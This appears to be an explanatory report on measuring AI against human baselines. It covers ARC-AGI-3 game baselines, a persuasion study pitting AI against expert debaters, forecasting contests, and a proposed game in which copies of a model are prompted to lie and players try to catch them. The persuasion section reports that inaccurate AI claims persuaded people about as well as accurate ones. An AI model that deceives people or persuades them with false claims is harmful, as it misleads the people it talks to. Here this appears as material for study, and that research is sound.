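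| Payment | $115–140 per session, plus $5 per solved game | Recruited through Prolific; the paper gives no rate |
| Time limit for people | 20 to 30 minutes per game | 120 seconds per game |
| Time limit for models | 12 hours per game in the original set-up | 120 seconds of game time, with pauses to think |
| What people saw | A coloured grid | Moving images at 60 frames per second |
| What models received | Numbers as text | Screenshots, a description and their own notes |

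People playing a game for the first time may already have relevant experience. People at the San Francisco centre tried about nine games per session, so by the last game they knew what sort of puzzle to expect. AI GameStore's participants may have played the originals for years. When 25 people compared the ten public games with clips of the originals, they rated the mechanics 86 out of 100 for similarity.

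Whether a game is new to a model also depends on the model's training data. While testing Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, ARC Prize noticed that the model correctly matched numbers to colours, although the prompt didn't explain the mapping. The foundation inferred that the model had been trained on similar puzzles. Keeping games private prevents a model from memorising their answers, but it can still be trained on thousands of similar games.

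The time limits favour different skills. A two-minute limit rewards a quick start more than eventual mastery, so a person who would have overtaken everyone in the tenth minute gets no credit for it. One advantage of AI GameStore's short, fixed limit is that a player who gets stuck still has a score when time runs out. ARC-AGI-3 has no action count for someone who never completes a level, so its baseline must exclude that person.

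### Which person is "human level"?

Suppose ten people start a new game scored from 0 to 100, where 90 counts as solving it. Four give up early, with 0, 5, 10 and 15 points. The other six play to the end and score 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 95. A model scores 45.

| Human standard | Human result | Model's result |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all ten who started | 35 | 45: above human level |
| Median of the six who finished | 55 | 45: below human level |
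| Best player | 95 | 45: less than half of human level |
| Games that at least one person solved | 100% | 0% |

Leaving out the four quitters raises the human median from 35 to 55. Excluding them is reasonable if they were interrupted, for example by a phone call, but if they quit because they were stuck, the higher median represents only people who are good at the game.

The last two standards also rise as researchers test more people, even if everyone has the same ability. If each person has a 10% chance of solving any given game, one person will solve about 10% of the games, ten people will solve about 65% between them, and fifty will solve about 99.5%.

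### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of its games, because at least two people completed every level of each one. But the foundation required this of every game it included. It revised or dropped games that did not pass, and it tested 414 candidates and kept 135. If one person in five can solve a game, at least two of ten testers will solve it about 62% of the time, so the rule can admit games that most people fail.

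Many people failed to solve the public games. ARC Prize's figures list 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) ended in a solution. All ten people who played one game solved it, but only two of the twelve who played another did, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for that game's last level. In 15 of the 25 games, more than half the plays ended without a solution. A model that finished one of these 15 games, however slowly, would have got further than the median person who started it.

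Even the 42% figure may exclude some people who struggled. The technical report counts a session as an attempt only if the person took more than 30 actions. It also excludes people who rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which describes the previous benchmark, counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt.

The 42% figure may also understate what people can do, because it counts every abandoned game as a failure, as does the lower worst-case bound for RogueAI. Half the unsuccessful attempts on ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six minutes, far short of the 20-minute limit, so many people gave up instead of running out of time. The $5 bonus gave them a reason to leave a hard game and look for an easier one. More of them might have succeeded with a larger reward for persistence.

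Critics had already raised this problem about ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* calculated that the average participant solved at most 53% of the tasks they tried, although people as a group could solve them all. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, critics objected to using the second-best human result as the baseline and to comparing a human "100%" with model scores below 1%. The human figure was the share of games that at least one person could solve, while the model scores measured squared efficiency.

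ARC Prize answered the first objection by switching to the median. Its core claim is still that people can solve the games, and it says that at least five out of about ten people typically beat each one. This is good evidence that the games aren't impossible, but it doesn't show how an ordinary person would score under the models' rules.

One of the public games, re86, gives some idea. Of the 11 people who played it, the median player completed six of its eight levels. Because a game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, that person could score at most

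(1 + 2 + … + 6)/(1 + 2 + … + 8) = 21/36 = 58%

even without wasting a single move. GPT-6's 62.7% in the standard harness was well short of ARC Prize's human standard, but it may already have been above what a typical person would score. The private games are harder for people as well as for models, which makes this more likely, but the human replays that ARC Prize has released cover only the public ones.

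## Persuasion and forecasting contests that select strong human opponents

The human standard in ARC-AGI-3 came from members of the public who signed up for a session in San Francisco. Researchers can also use a contest to find skilled people and then test them against AI under controlled conditions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this for persuasion in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, which reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

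### Finding people who can persuade

Before the first experiment, 1,154 British Prolific workers spent three weeks competing to change strangers' minds about political issues. The tournament had four rounds and 9,475 conversations, and the best performers in each round advanced to the next. The researchers invited roughly the top 10% to compete with AI, and 87 did.

The researchers also recruited experts who might never have entered an online tournament. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations on the job. For comparison, they included 132 Prolific workers not selected for skill.

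The top four in each expert group won between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged at least £8 and depended on how well they did relative to AI. The debaters chose the policy issues they expected to argue best, and every other group had to use the same ones.

The people they tried to persuade ("persuadees") also came from Prolific. The platform randomly assigned each one to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation, and persuadees were not told whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade mainly by providing information.

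### How far people moved

Persuadees rated their agreement with a policy on three scales from 0 to 100, once before the conversation and once after it. The researchers averaged the three ratings and compared the result with the control group's, who had chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. If similar people averaged 58 after talking to a persuader and 50 after the control chat, the persuader's effect would be 8 points. Many people may have moved a little without crossing the middle of the scale, so an 8-point effect doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides.

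| Persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 for the top 10% | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes, 7 days' notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, prizes, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
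| Debaters after coaching | 43 | As above, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI's effect was about 13 points, and its lead over every group was statistically significant. The first four leads compare each group with AI's average across three experiments. The uncoached debaters were 6.0 points behind the AI in their own experiment. AI also led on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

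Dropouts don't explain AI's lead over human persuaders. Between 3.5% and 5% of persuadees gave no final rating, and in the first two experiments those talking to humans were more likely to leave. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this with Lee bounds, which remove ratings from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have lost the same share. AI stayed ahead whether they removed the highest ratings or the lowest.

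Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted the persuadees again. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes five to ten months after a conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 2.4.

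### Did the tournament find the best persuaders?

The tournament winners did 2.5 points better than the unselected laypeople, but they also had higher pay, bigger prizes and about 13 practice conversations each. Some of the difference may come from those advantages, or from the motivation of people willing to return for four rounds.

Luck probably had a large influence on who won. The published intervals imply that attitude changes had a standard deviation of very roughly 18 points across conversations. A persuader's average over 13 conversations would then have a standard error of about 5 points (18/√13). True differences between persuaders in the same group seem to have been much smaller, with a standard deviation of perhaps two points at most. A tournament this noisy can select a group that is somewhat better than average, but it will miss many of the best persuaders.

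The researchers measured the winners in new conversations, so lucky tournament scores did not inflate the 7.2 points. But the new conversations left out any gifted persuader who was eliminated in the first round because of two stubborn partners.

For the same reason, we can't learn much about any one person from the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, counting the coached debaters twice, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded AI's; the highest was 9.9 points. However, their method pulls each estimate towards the group's average when there is little data, and a debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. Without that adjustment, three persuaders scored significantly above AI, but about 16 would have done so by chance if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as AI. The data therefore contain no sign of a human who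 beats AI, though one exceptional person could have gone unnoticed.

### Slowing the AI down

Of the 56 debaters, 43 came back for coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also ask what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript. After eight hours of coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval of −0.5 to 2.5.

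The same experiment included an AI limited to human speed and message length. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers made the limited AI wait about 92 seconds and aim for 51 words on average.

Models don't follow word limits precisely, so the researchers reset the target each day:

new target = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

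E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If E were 51 words and a model had averaged 61 words halfway through, its target for the remaining half would be (51 − 0.5 × 61)/0.5, or 41 words.

The limited AI and the coached debaters tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limited AI did 4.2 points worse than the AI without limits. The platform randomly assigned persuadees to the same models with or without the limits, so the limits must have caused that drop, apart from random error.

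An open contest on a public site might have shown that an AI beat visitors in debates and wrote longer messages, but not whether the length caused the wins. The AI would also have differed from its human opponents in knowledge, tone and choice of argument. Comparing people who wrote long messages with people who wrote short ones would not have helped much either, because those who write more may also know more or care more.

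The experiment changed speed and length together, so it doesn't show how much each matters. Two more conditions, a fast AI with short messages and a slow AI with long ones, would separate them. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains most of AI's advantage. The limits on speed and length cut that number from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across 13 experimental conditions the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. But nobody randomly assigned the number of claims on its own, so the evidence for this explanation is still correlational.

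Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and persuadees' suspicions that their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

The tie also depends on the chat platform's restrictions. The platform blocked copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers could work faster than these debaters did.

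### A pound for Save the Children

The last experiment used real money because people can change a number on a scale without giving anything up. The people being persuaded received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

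Compared with a control chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did also gave more. The ratio of about three to one is much less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

People gave away a small bonus they had just received, not money from their own bank accounts, and nobody asked for a monthly donation. The canvassers also had to work by text, so the result doesn't show who would raise more on a doorstep. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

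### First place in the Metaculus Cup

Two forecasting results from 2026 appear to conflict. The forecasting website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which people and bots predict news events. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in September, the first time an AI had won the Cup. But *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters finished very slightly ahead of ten leading bots in a separate comparison that summer.

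In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans. A bot's rank in the Cup is weak evidence for this because it depends on who else entered and how often they took part, as CICERO's rank in its Diplomacy league did. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary of research by Metaculus, reports that one of its bots came 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, which puts it in the top 3%. The bot also came 33rd against the 54 people who had answered most of the questions, which puts it in the bottom half of that group.

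The leaders' scores can also be very close. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the summer leaderboard on 20 August, with a bot called laertes on 661 points and the human in second place on 621. In a Metaculus tournament that spring, a leading bot's score typically varied by 30 to 40 points from one question to the next. The two contests score forecasts slightly differently, but one surprising event could probably have reversed the order. De Neufville, who works with one of the AI companies in the Cup, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict tests.

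The Cup result is still reasonable evidence that the AI entrants were better than the average serious human, but much weaker evidence that they were better than the best human. If a contest has 60 serious entrants, 10 of them bots, and everyone is equally skilled, the chance that bots take the top two places is 10/60 × 9/59, or about 2.5%. Bots built on similar models may also make similar forecasts, in which case they would tend to have lucky seasons together.

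### The same questions for both teams

In FutureEval, the series that Wilson reports on, the bots compete against Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes as hand-picked. The Pro Forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

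Metaculus then gives the bot team a head-to-head score on each question. For a yes-or-no question, this is

100 × ln(b/h)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened, and h is the probability that the human team gave. If the Pros gave 80% and the bots gave 76%, the bots score about −5. Equal forecasts score zero, however hard the question was.

Comparing the teams question by question removes most of the luck that affects both. Suppose each team's own score has a standard deviation of 40 points across questions, because some events surprise everybody, and the two teams' scores have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation of the difference is

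√(40² + 40² − 2 × 0.9 × 40 × 40) ≈ 18

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* put the bots 1.25 points behind on 99 shared questions, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. That is close to the margin of about 3.5 points expected for the average difference when both teams answer the same 99 questions. If each team had answered a separate set of 99, the margin would have been about 11 points.

In the summer, the bots were 0.26 points behind (p = 0.935), which is like giving an event 79.8% when the Pros gave it 80%. A year earlier they had been 20 points behind, which is like giving it 65%. The summer p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the teams may not have been equally good, but the bots are no longer anywhere near 20 points behind on questions like these.

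A benchmark can lose this advantage if its human forecasts are old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares new models with people who have outstanding forecasting records, but those people last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024. The finding therefore relies on statistical extrapolation rather than new human forecasts of the same events.

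### How equal bots can look better than equal experts

Suppose ten professionals and 100 bots answer the same 100 questions, and all 110 are equally skilled. Luck gives each entrant's average score a standard error of 4 points. It typically raises the top score by 1.54 standard errors (about 6 points) for the best of ten and 2.51 (about 10 points) for the best of 100. Luck also raised the top scores of companies that published the best of many versions on Chatbot Arena.

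| | Average score, first 100 questions | Expected score, next 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Top professional of 10 | +6 | 0 |
| Top bot of 100 | +10 | 0 |

The top bot seems to be 4 points better than the top professional only because there were more bots. A bot would take first place in this contest 91% of the time.

FutureEval avoids this inflation by choosing its bots on one set of questions and testing them on another. In spring, Metaculus picked the ten bots with the best results on questions that the Pros had not answered, then compared the bot team with the Pro team on the 99 questions they shared. Metaculus also published a ranking of individual Pros and bots, but warned that comparing more entrants makes it more likely that someone is ranked wrongly by luck.

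In the summer, Pros took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, although far more bots had entered. The bots tied the Pros only as a team, perhaps because combining forecasts cancels more of their individual mistakes. That team was a small selection of strong bots, and a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind the Pros. According to Alexander, AI entrants in contests like these are usually specialised systems made by forecasting companies, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind.

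### Experts and everyone else

Strong opponents make an AI's win harder to dismiss. If AI had beaten only the unselected laypeople, a critic could have said that the laypeople didn't know how to argue or weren't trying. Those objections are harder to make about the world-champion debaters, who also lost despite having three weeks to prepare and £1,000 at stake.

Even so, the debaters may not have been close to the limit of human skill. Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners all moved people by 7 to 8 points, despite very different training. Perhaps short text chats with strangers leave little room for skill, or the best human persuaders work in other fields. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and so might a friend or doctor the person already trusts.

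Results against experts also don't show how ordinary people compare with AI. In persuasion, that comparison comes from 132 unselected laypeople, whose gap with AI was nearly twice as large as the debaters' gap in the same table. FutureEval has no such group. A tie with ten hand-picked professionals means the bots would probably beat most people, but doesn't show by how much.

The persuadees were not a random sample of the public either, since they had chosen to take paid studies, and many took part several times. AI's lead held in their first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined, but every subgroup contained only people willing to spend about 14 minutes discussing politics with a stranger.

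## Designing a public game that supports stronger conclusions

RogueAI's visitors picked the lying model in 56.6% of sessions, but nobody knows how many people played those sessions or how often the same visitors would have caught a human liar. A stricter version of the game, here called Two Suspects, could answer both questions. For two weeks, visitors to a website would read a short case file about a stolen painting, question two suspects by text for up to six minutes, and accuse one of them. One suspect would tell the truth and the other would lie about where they were on the night of the theft. When the suspects are AIs, both would be copies of the same model with the same instructions, except for the line telling one of them to lie.

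### One claim, written before the game opens

The game's owners start by writing the sentence they hope to publish: "US adults questioning two suspects by text for the first time identify the liar less often when the suspects are copies of this model, given this prompt, than when they are people." The target population is US adults, even though the players will be whoever visits the site.

They then preregister one main analysis. It takes the share of first games in which players accused the liar, and subtracts the share for human suspects from the share for the tested model. They can still analyze anything else in the data, such as whether older players do better, but they must label those results exploratory.

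The preregistration also fixes who counts as a first-time player, which games the owners will exclude, and the closing date. If the owners instead tested the result every evening and closed the game as soon as it became statistically significant, they would find a false difference more than 20% of the time over 14 evenings, rather than the intended 5%.

### Four kinds of suspect, drawn at random

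Each new player meets one of four kinds of suspect:

- two copies of the tested model
- two people whom the owners pay to play the part
- two copies of a weak bot that keeps contradicting itself when it lies, as a manipulation check
- two copies of an older reference model that never changes

A random draw with fixed odds assigns players to the four conditions. If a popular video sends thousands of teenagers to the site one day, each condition gets its share of them. Unlike on turingtest.live, the odds must not depend on which suspects have been winning. The server also has to save each player's draw, or players could reload the page until they got suspects they liked.

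Random assignment is harder with human suspects because they are not always free. If the site gave players an AI whenever no person was available, the human games would cluster at quiet times and the draw would no longer be random. Two Suspects therefore opens only from 5 to 9 p.m., when paid suspects are on duty. Every new player waits until a human pair is free, and then the server makes the draw. If it picks an AI, the human pair goes back to waiting. This wastes some of the pair's time, but players wait equally long in every condition, and anyone who gives up while waiting leaves before the draw.

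### Keeping the model still

The owners use a dated snapshot of the tested model and save its full prompt, randomness setting, reply length limit and the formula that delays its messages. They also log every change to the website, including new advertisements. If the company offers only a model name that can point to different versions, the owners can send the model the same 20 questions every morning and look for a sudden change in the answers.

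The reference model should have public weights and run on the owners' computer, so that no company can replace or withdraw it. Suppose players catch the tested model in 55% of games in the first week and 61% in the second. If their rate against the reference model also rises, from 60% to 66%, the players have probably changed, because the reference model has not. If that rate stays at 60%, it is more likely that the tested model or the service that runs it has changed. Players might also have learned a trick that works only on the tested model, so the owners would still need to read some transcripts.

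With 150 reference games a week, the week-to-week change has a margin of error of about 11 points, so this check would detect only a large shift. The reference model becomes more useful if the owners reopen the game a year later with a newer model. They would then have 300 old games and 300 new ones against the same opponent, and the margin would be about 8 points.

### How many games are enough

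To tell a true rate p₁ from a chance rate p₀, the number of games required is about

n = (1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true rate is p₁. For RogueAI's rate of 56.6% and a chance rate of 50%, n is about 450. RogueAI had 415 verdicts, which is only slightly too few, provided the verdicts were independent.

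Comparing two conditions takes more games because both rates are uncertain. The owners need about 890 games in each condition to detect the same 6.6-point gap between the tested model and human suspects. They plan for 900 games with the tested model, 900 with people, 300 with the weak bot and 300 with the reference model, a total of 2,400 first games.

Games by the same person are not independent, because a good player tends to win all of them. If everyone plays m games, the number of games required grows by the factor

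1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two games by the same player. If players' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ is roughly 0.1² divided by 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.04. With four games each, the factor is 1.12, and the 450 games become 504.

The correction is much larger when a few people play a great deal. Suppose 300 people play once and ten people play 30 times, which makes 600 games. The average is about two games each, but half of the games belong to the ten regulars. In the formula, m should be the average weighted by games, found by adding up the squares of everyone's number of games and dividing by the total. That gives

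m = (300 × 1² + 10 × 30²)/600 = 15.5

The factor is then 1.58, so the 600 games provide about as much information as 380 independent ones. Participation in real games can be even more uneven. *The CrowdWater game* describes a public game in which volunteers classify water levels by comparing pictures. Players classified 148 observations on average, with a median of 12, while the five most active players averaged 1,829. Those five alone raise the weighted m above 700.

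### First games and later games

The main result uses only each person's first game, so it needs no correction for repeat players, and nobody has practised on the site. The server can recognise most returning players, but some will clear their cookies or switch to a phone, so it helps to ask people whether they have played before. *Is the Web as good as the lab?* (Germine, Nakayama and colleagues, 2012) found that on TestMyBrain, a website where volunteers take cognitive tests, between 2% and 6% of those who finished said they had taken the test before.

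A first game does not show how people would do against a liar they meet every day. A separate study of learning can use the later games to address that. From the second game on, Two Suspects uses only AI suspects, so that it needs fewer paid human ones, and it draws the case file at random so that the fourth game is not always the hardest. But players choose whether to come back, so accuracy could still rise because weaker players leave. The paid panel described below avoids most of this problem because its members agree in advance to play four games.

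### Counting the people who leave

Zhou and Fishbach showed that web experiments can give badly misleading results when quitting differs between conditions. In their first study, between 30% and 50% of participants quit. In another, they asked people to imagine applying either eyeliner or aftershave. Collins reports in a press account, *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, that those who finished the eyeliner task weighed about 23 pounds less than those who finished the aftershave task. The difference arose because more of the men quit the eyeliner task, so women made up 43% of those who finished it, compared with 30% for the aftershave task.

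But if men weigh 30 pounds more than women on average, the 13-point difference in the share of women accounts for only about 4 of the 23 pounds. The rest must have come from chance or from other differences between the people who stayed.

The gun-control experiment is more worrying because its false result was believable. Half of the 198 participants had to explain their position in writing, and this group seemed to become more supportive of gun control. But 36% of the group had quit, compared with nobody in the other half, and most of those who quit opposed gun control.

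The same thing could happen in Two Suspects. Suppose players would catch human and AI liars equally often, 55% of the time, if everyone finished the game. People type more slowly than the model, so 200 of the 1,000 players who draw human suspects get bored and leave. Only 80 of those 200 would have been right. Among the 800 who stay, 470 are right, or almost 59%. If nobody leaves the AI games, the rate there stays at 55%, and the model appears to be a better liar than people by nearly four points.

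The owners therefore save a record for every player at the moment of the draw, not when the verdict comes in. They ask players who press the "leave" button whom they would accuse now and why they are leaving: they already know the answer, they are stuck, they are bored, they have run out of time, or something broke. Some players will close the tab instead, but the server still records how many messages they had read.

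Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023), in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, recommend plotting the number of people who leave at each step, with a separate line for each condition. Dropout before the conditions diverge can make the sample less typical, but it doesn't bias the comparison. If the lines separate after that point, the comparison is in doubt, and the game's owners should report worst-case bounds next to the main result. Lo and colleagues reviewed 131 articles in a journal of political experiments and found that 60% did not mention dropout.

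The problem is hard to prevent altogether. Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout by explaining why it mattered and having people write out a promise to answer the open-ended questions. But in *Data Replicada #6*, Joe and Leif (2020) had less success with a writing task that many more people quit in one condition than in the other. They reran the study with 2,101 people and gave half of them a tedious vowel-counting exercise first, hoping that careless participants would quit or fail it before they reached the writing task. Far fewer people quit the writing task, but the gap between the conditions remained. Two Suspects can ask for a promise before the draw, since that takes only one sentence, but it still needs the log.

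Quitting is common even in short games. In a grammar game described in *To Quiz or to Shoot When Practicing Grammar?*, 42% of players stopped before the end of the first round.

### Who comes to play

A game's advertisement affects who chooses to play. August, Oliveira and colleagues found in *Framing Effect* that the slogan for an online experiment can bias the sample. "Can you outwit a lying AI?" would presumably attract more competitive people than "Help scientists study deception". The game's owners can show each slogan to a random half of the people who see the advertisement and record which one each player clicked.

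Players' motives also affect how they behave once they join. In *Types of Motivation Affect Study Selection, Attention, and Dropouts in Online Experiments*, Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke (2017) asked 7,674 volunteers in three web studies why they were taking part. Those who took part out of boredom paid less attention and quit more often than those who wanted to help science. Jun and colleagues warn that removing inattentive players can make a sample less representative, because it leaves out bored people, who are also part of the public.

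Volunteers can still produce good data. Germine and colleagues compared 4,080 unpaid web volunteers with three laboratory samples on a difficult test of memory for faces. The volunteers did better than one sample, about as well as another and worse than the third. Their scores were about as consistent as those from the laboratories. The analysis included only people who finished every test, so the results don't cover people who quit.

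Careful players may not be representative of the public. *Online volunteer laboratories for human subjects research* (Strange, Enos and colleagues, 2019) compared a pool of online volunteers with paid workers and national surveys. About 44% of the volunteers had no religion, roughly twice the share in a national face-to-face survey. Yet when the researchers repeated six well-known experiments on the volunteers, all six effects were about the same size as in the original studies.

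Differences between conditions may therefore carry over to other people better than the scores themselves. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) also supports this. In its controlled tests, Llama's win rate with a persona was about 20 points lower against undergraduates than against Prolific workers, but adding the persona raised the win rate by 19 points with the undergraduates and 18 with the Prolific workers. Those two estimates have wide margins of error, so the close match is partly luck, but the result is still a good reason for Two Suspects to make its main claim about a difference between conditions.

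### Reweighting by age and AI experience

The owners will also want to say how often US adults would catch the lying model, so the mix of players matters. Before the draw, the site asks players their age and whether they ever use ChatGPT, using a national survey's wording. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 61% of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, as do 55% of those aged 30 to 49, 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and 19% of those 65 and over. Combining these rates with rough population shares for the four age groups gives the second column below. The players and their scores are invented.

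| Group | Share of US adults | Share of players | Weight | Caught the liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, uses ChatGPT | 30% | 60% | 0.50 | 62% |
| Under 50, doesn't | 23% | 10% | 2.30 | 54% |
| 50 and over, uses ChatGPT | 13% | 20% | 0.65 | 58% |
| 50 and over, doesn't | 34% | 10% | 3.40 | 50% |

The weight is the share of adults divided by the share of players. Without weights, players caught the liar in

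0.60 × 62 + 0.10 × 54 + 0.20 × 58 + 0.10 × 50 = 59.2%

of games. With weights, the figure is

0.30 × 62 + 0.23 × 54 + 0.13 × 58 + 0.34 × 50 = 55.6%

Young ChatGPT users did best and were over-represented, so the unweighted figure was too high. Weighting corrects this, but it makes the result depend heavily on the few older players who don't use ChatGPT, so the 900 weighted games are only about as precise as 470 unweighted ones. If no such players had taken part, weighting could not have made up for their absence.

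Suppose that people who love detective stories score 8 points higher than other people in each of these groups. They make up 80% of the players in each group but only 30% of the population. Every score in the last column is then too high by (0.80 − 0.30) × 8, or 4 points, and so is the weighted average. The true figure is 51.6%, and weights based on age and ChatGPT use can't reveal this. To correct the error, the owners would need to ask players whether they love detective stories and also know how many US adults do.

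Keen players probably volunteer more readily. Khazaal, van Singer and colleagues (2014), in *Does Self-Selection Affect Samples' Representativeness in Online Surveys?*, compared the characters of people who had answered surveys about the online game World of Warcraft with characters drawn at random. Among characters at the top level in the same version of the game, the volunteers' 99 characters had completed an average of 40% of the quest achievements, compared with 26% for the random sample.

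Weighting has had modest success in opinion surveys too. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tried many methods on surveys of volunteers, and the best cut the average error from 8.4 points to 6. The choice of traits to weight by mattered more than the choice of statistical method. Pew also cites two studies in which weighting by demographic traits often made little difference and sometimes increased the error.

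Age and AI experience may not be the right traits to weight by in this game. In the Turing tests, Jones and Bergen found that neither age nor how often people used chatbots consistently predicted who could spot the AI. If that holds for spotting liars, weighting by these traits would barely change the result, and the difference between players and the public would remain.

### A paid panel alongside

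Recruiting players from a sampled panel reduces self-selection more than weighting does. A survey company recruits a panel of people at random, then invites some of them to play Two Suspects for money. People can decline, but only those invited can play. The game's owners know how many people were invited and can compare those who accepted with those who declined. Prolific is less suitable because its workers sign up on their own and choose their studies.

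Suppose 450 panel members play their first game against the tested model during the same two weeks. If they catch the liar about as often as the public players do after weighting, that supports the public figure. If they do much worse, the panel's figure is the better estimate for US adults. The margin of error for the difference between the two figures is about 6 points, so the comparison probably wouldn't detect the 4-point error caused by the detective fans. But the owners can also ask panel members how much they like detective stories, which gives them the population figure they were missing.

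The public game is still worth running because it supplies most of the games, and the panel alone is too small to compare four kinds of suspect with any precision.

### Players and suspects who secretly use AI

A player could paste the suspects' answers into a chatbot and ask which one is lying, and the game would then measure the chatbot's judgment instead of the player's. A bonus for correct verdicts would give panel members a reason to do this.

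Estimates of hidden AI use vary widely. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro estimated that about a third of workers on Prolific, a site for paid online tasks, used AI to summarise scientific abstracts, which is an easy task to hand to AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave people a short survey about drones and suspected fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific of using AI, but more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a similar site.

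The largest count found a much lower rate of AI use. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to the studies they had completed. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. The workers had agreed to share their histories, and most also used other AI services the researchers couldn't see, so the true rate could be higher.

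In Two Suspects, the effect of chatbot help on scores depends on how accurate the chatbot is and how many players use it. RogueAI's classifier was right 19 percentage points more often than the players. If a chatbot were equally accurate and 1% of players used it, the average score would rise by a negligible 0.2 points. If a third of players used it, the average would rise by about 6 points, as much as the whole effect at the festival.

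The easiest defence against participants using AI is to ask them not to. None of the 50 Prolific workers whom Xu and Malkin asked to avoid AI seemed to have used it, but so few of the workers who weren't asked used it that this could be luck. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro cut the estimated rate of AI use from 27.6% to 15.9% by asking workers not to use it and showing the text as an image, which is harder to copy. Asking people afterwards whether they cheated is less useful, since only 11 of the 31 workers whom the researchers caught with strict criteria admitted it.

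The site should also record when a player copies text or switches to another tab. Copying is one of the best clues to who is using AI, and blocking it, though stricter, would remove that clue. The owners can then repeat the main analysis without the suspicious games, using a rule they set in advance to identify them.

Human suspects are a bigger risk because a suspect who pastes in a chatbot's lies turns a human game into an AI game. But there are only a few of them and they work fixed shifts, so the owners can supervise them and block pasting, as the persuasion experiments did.

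### Describing the human suspects

The main claim compares the model with "people", so readers will want to know who those people were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, has a section on human baselines that suits this game well. Under this standard, researchers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Researchers also report how the human test differed from the AI's, and explain their choice of summary figure if it is not the average or the measure they used for the AI.

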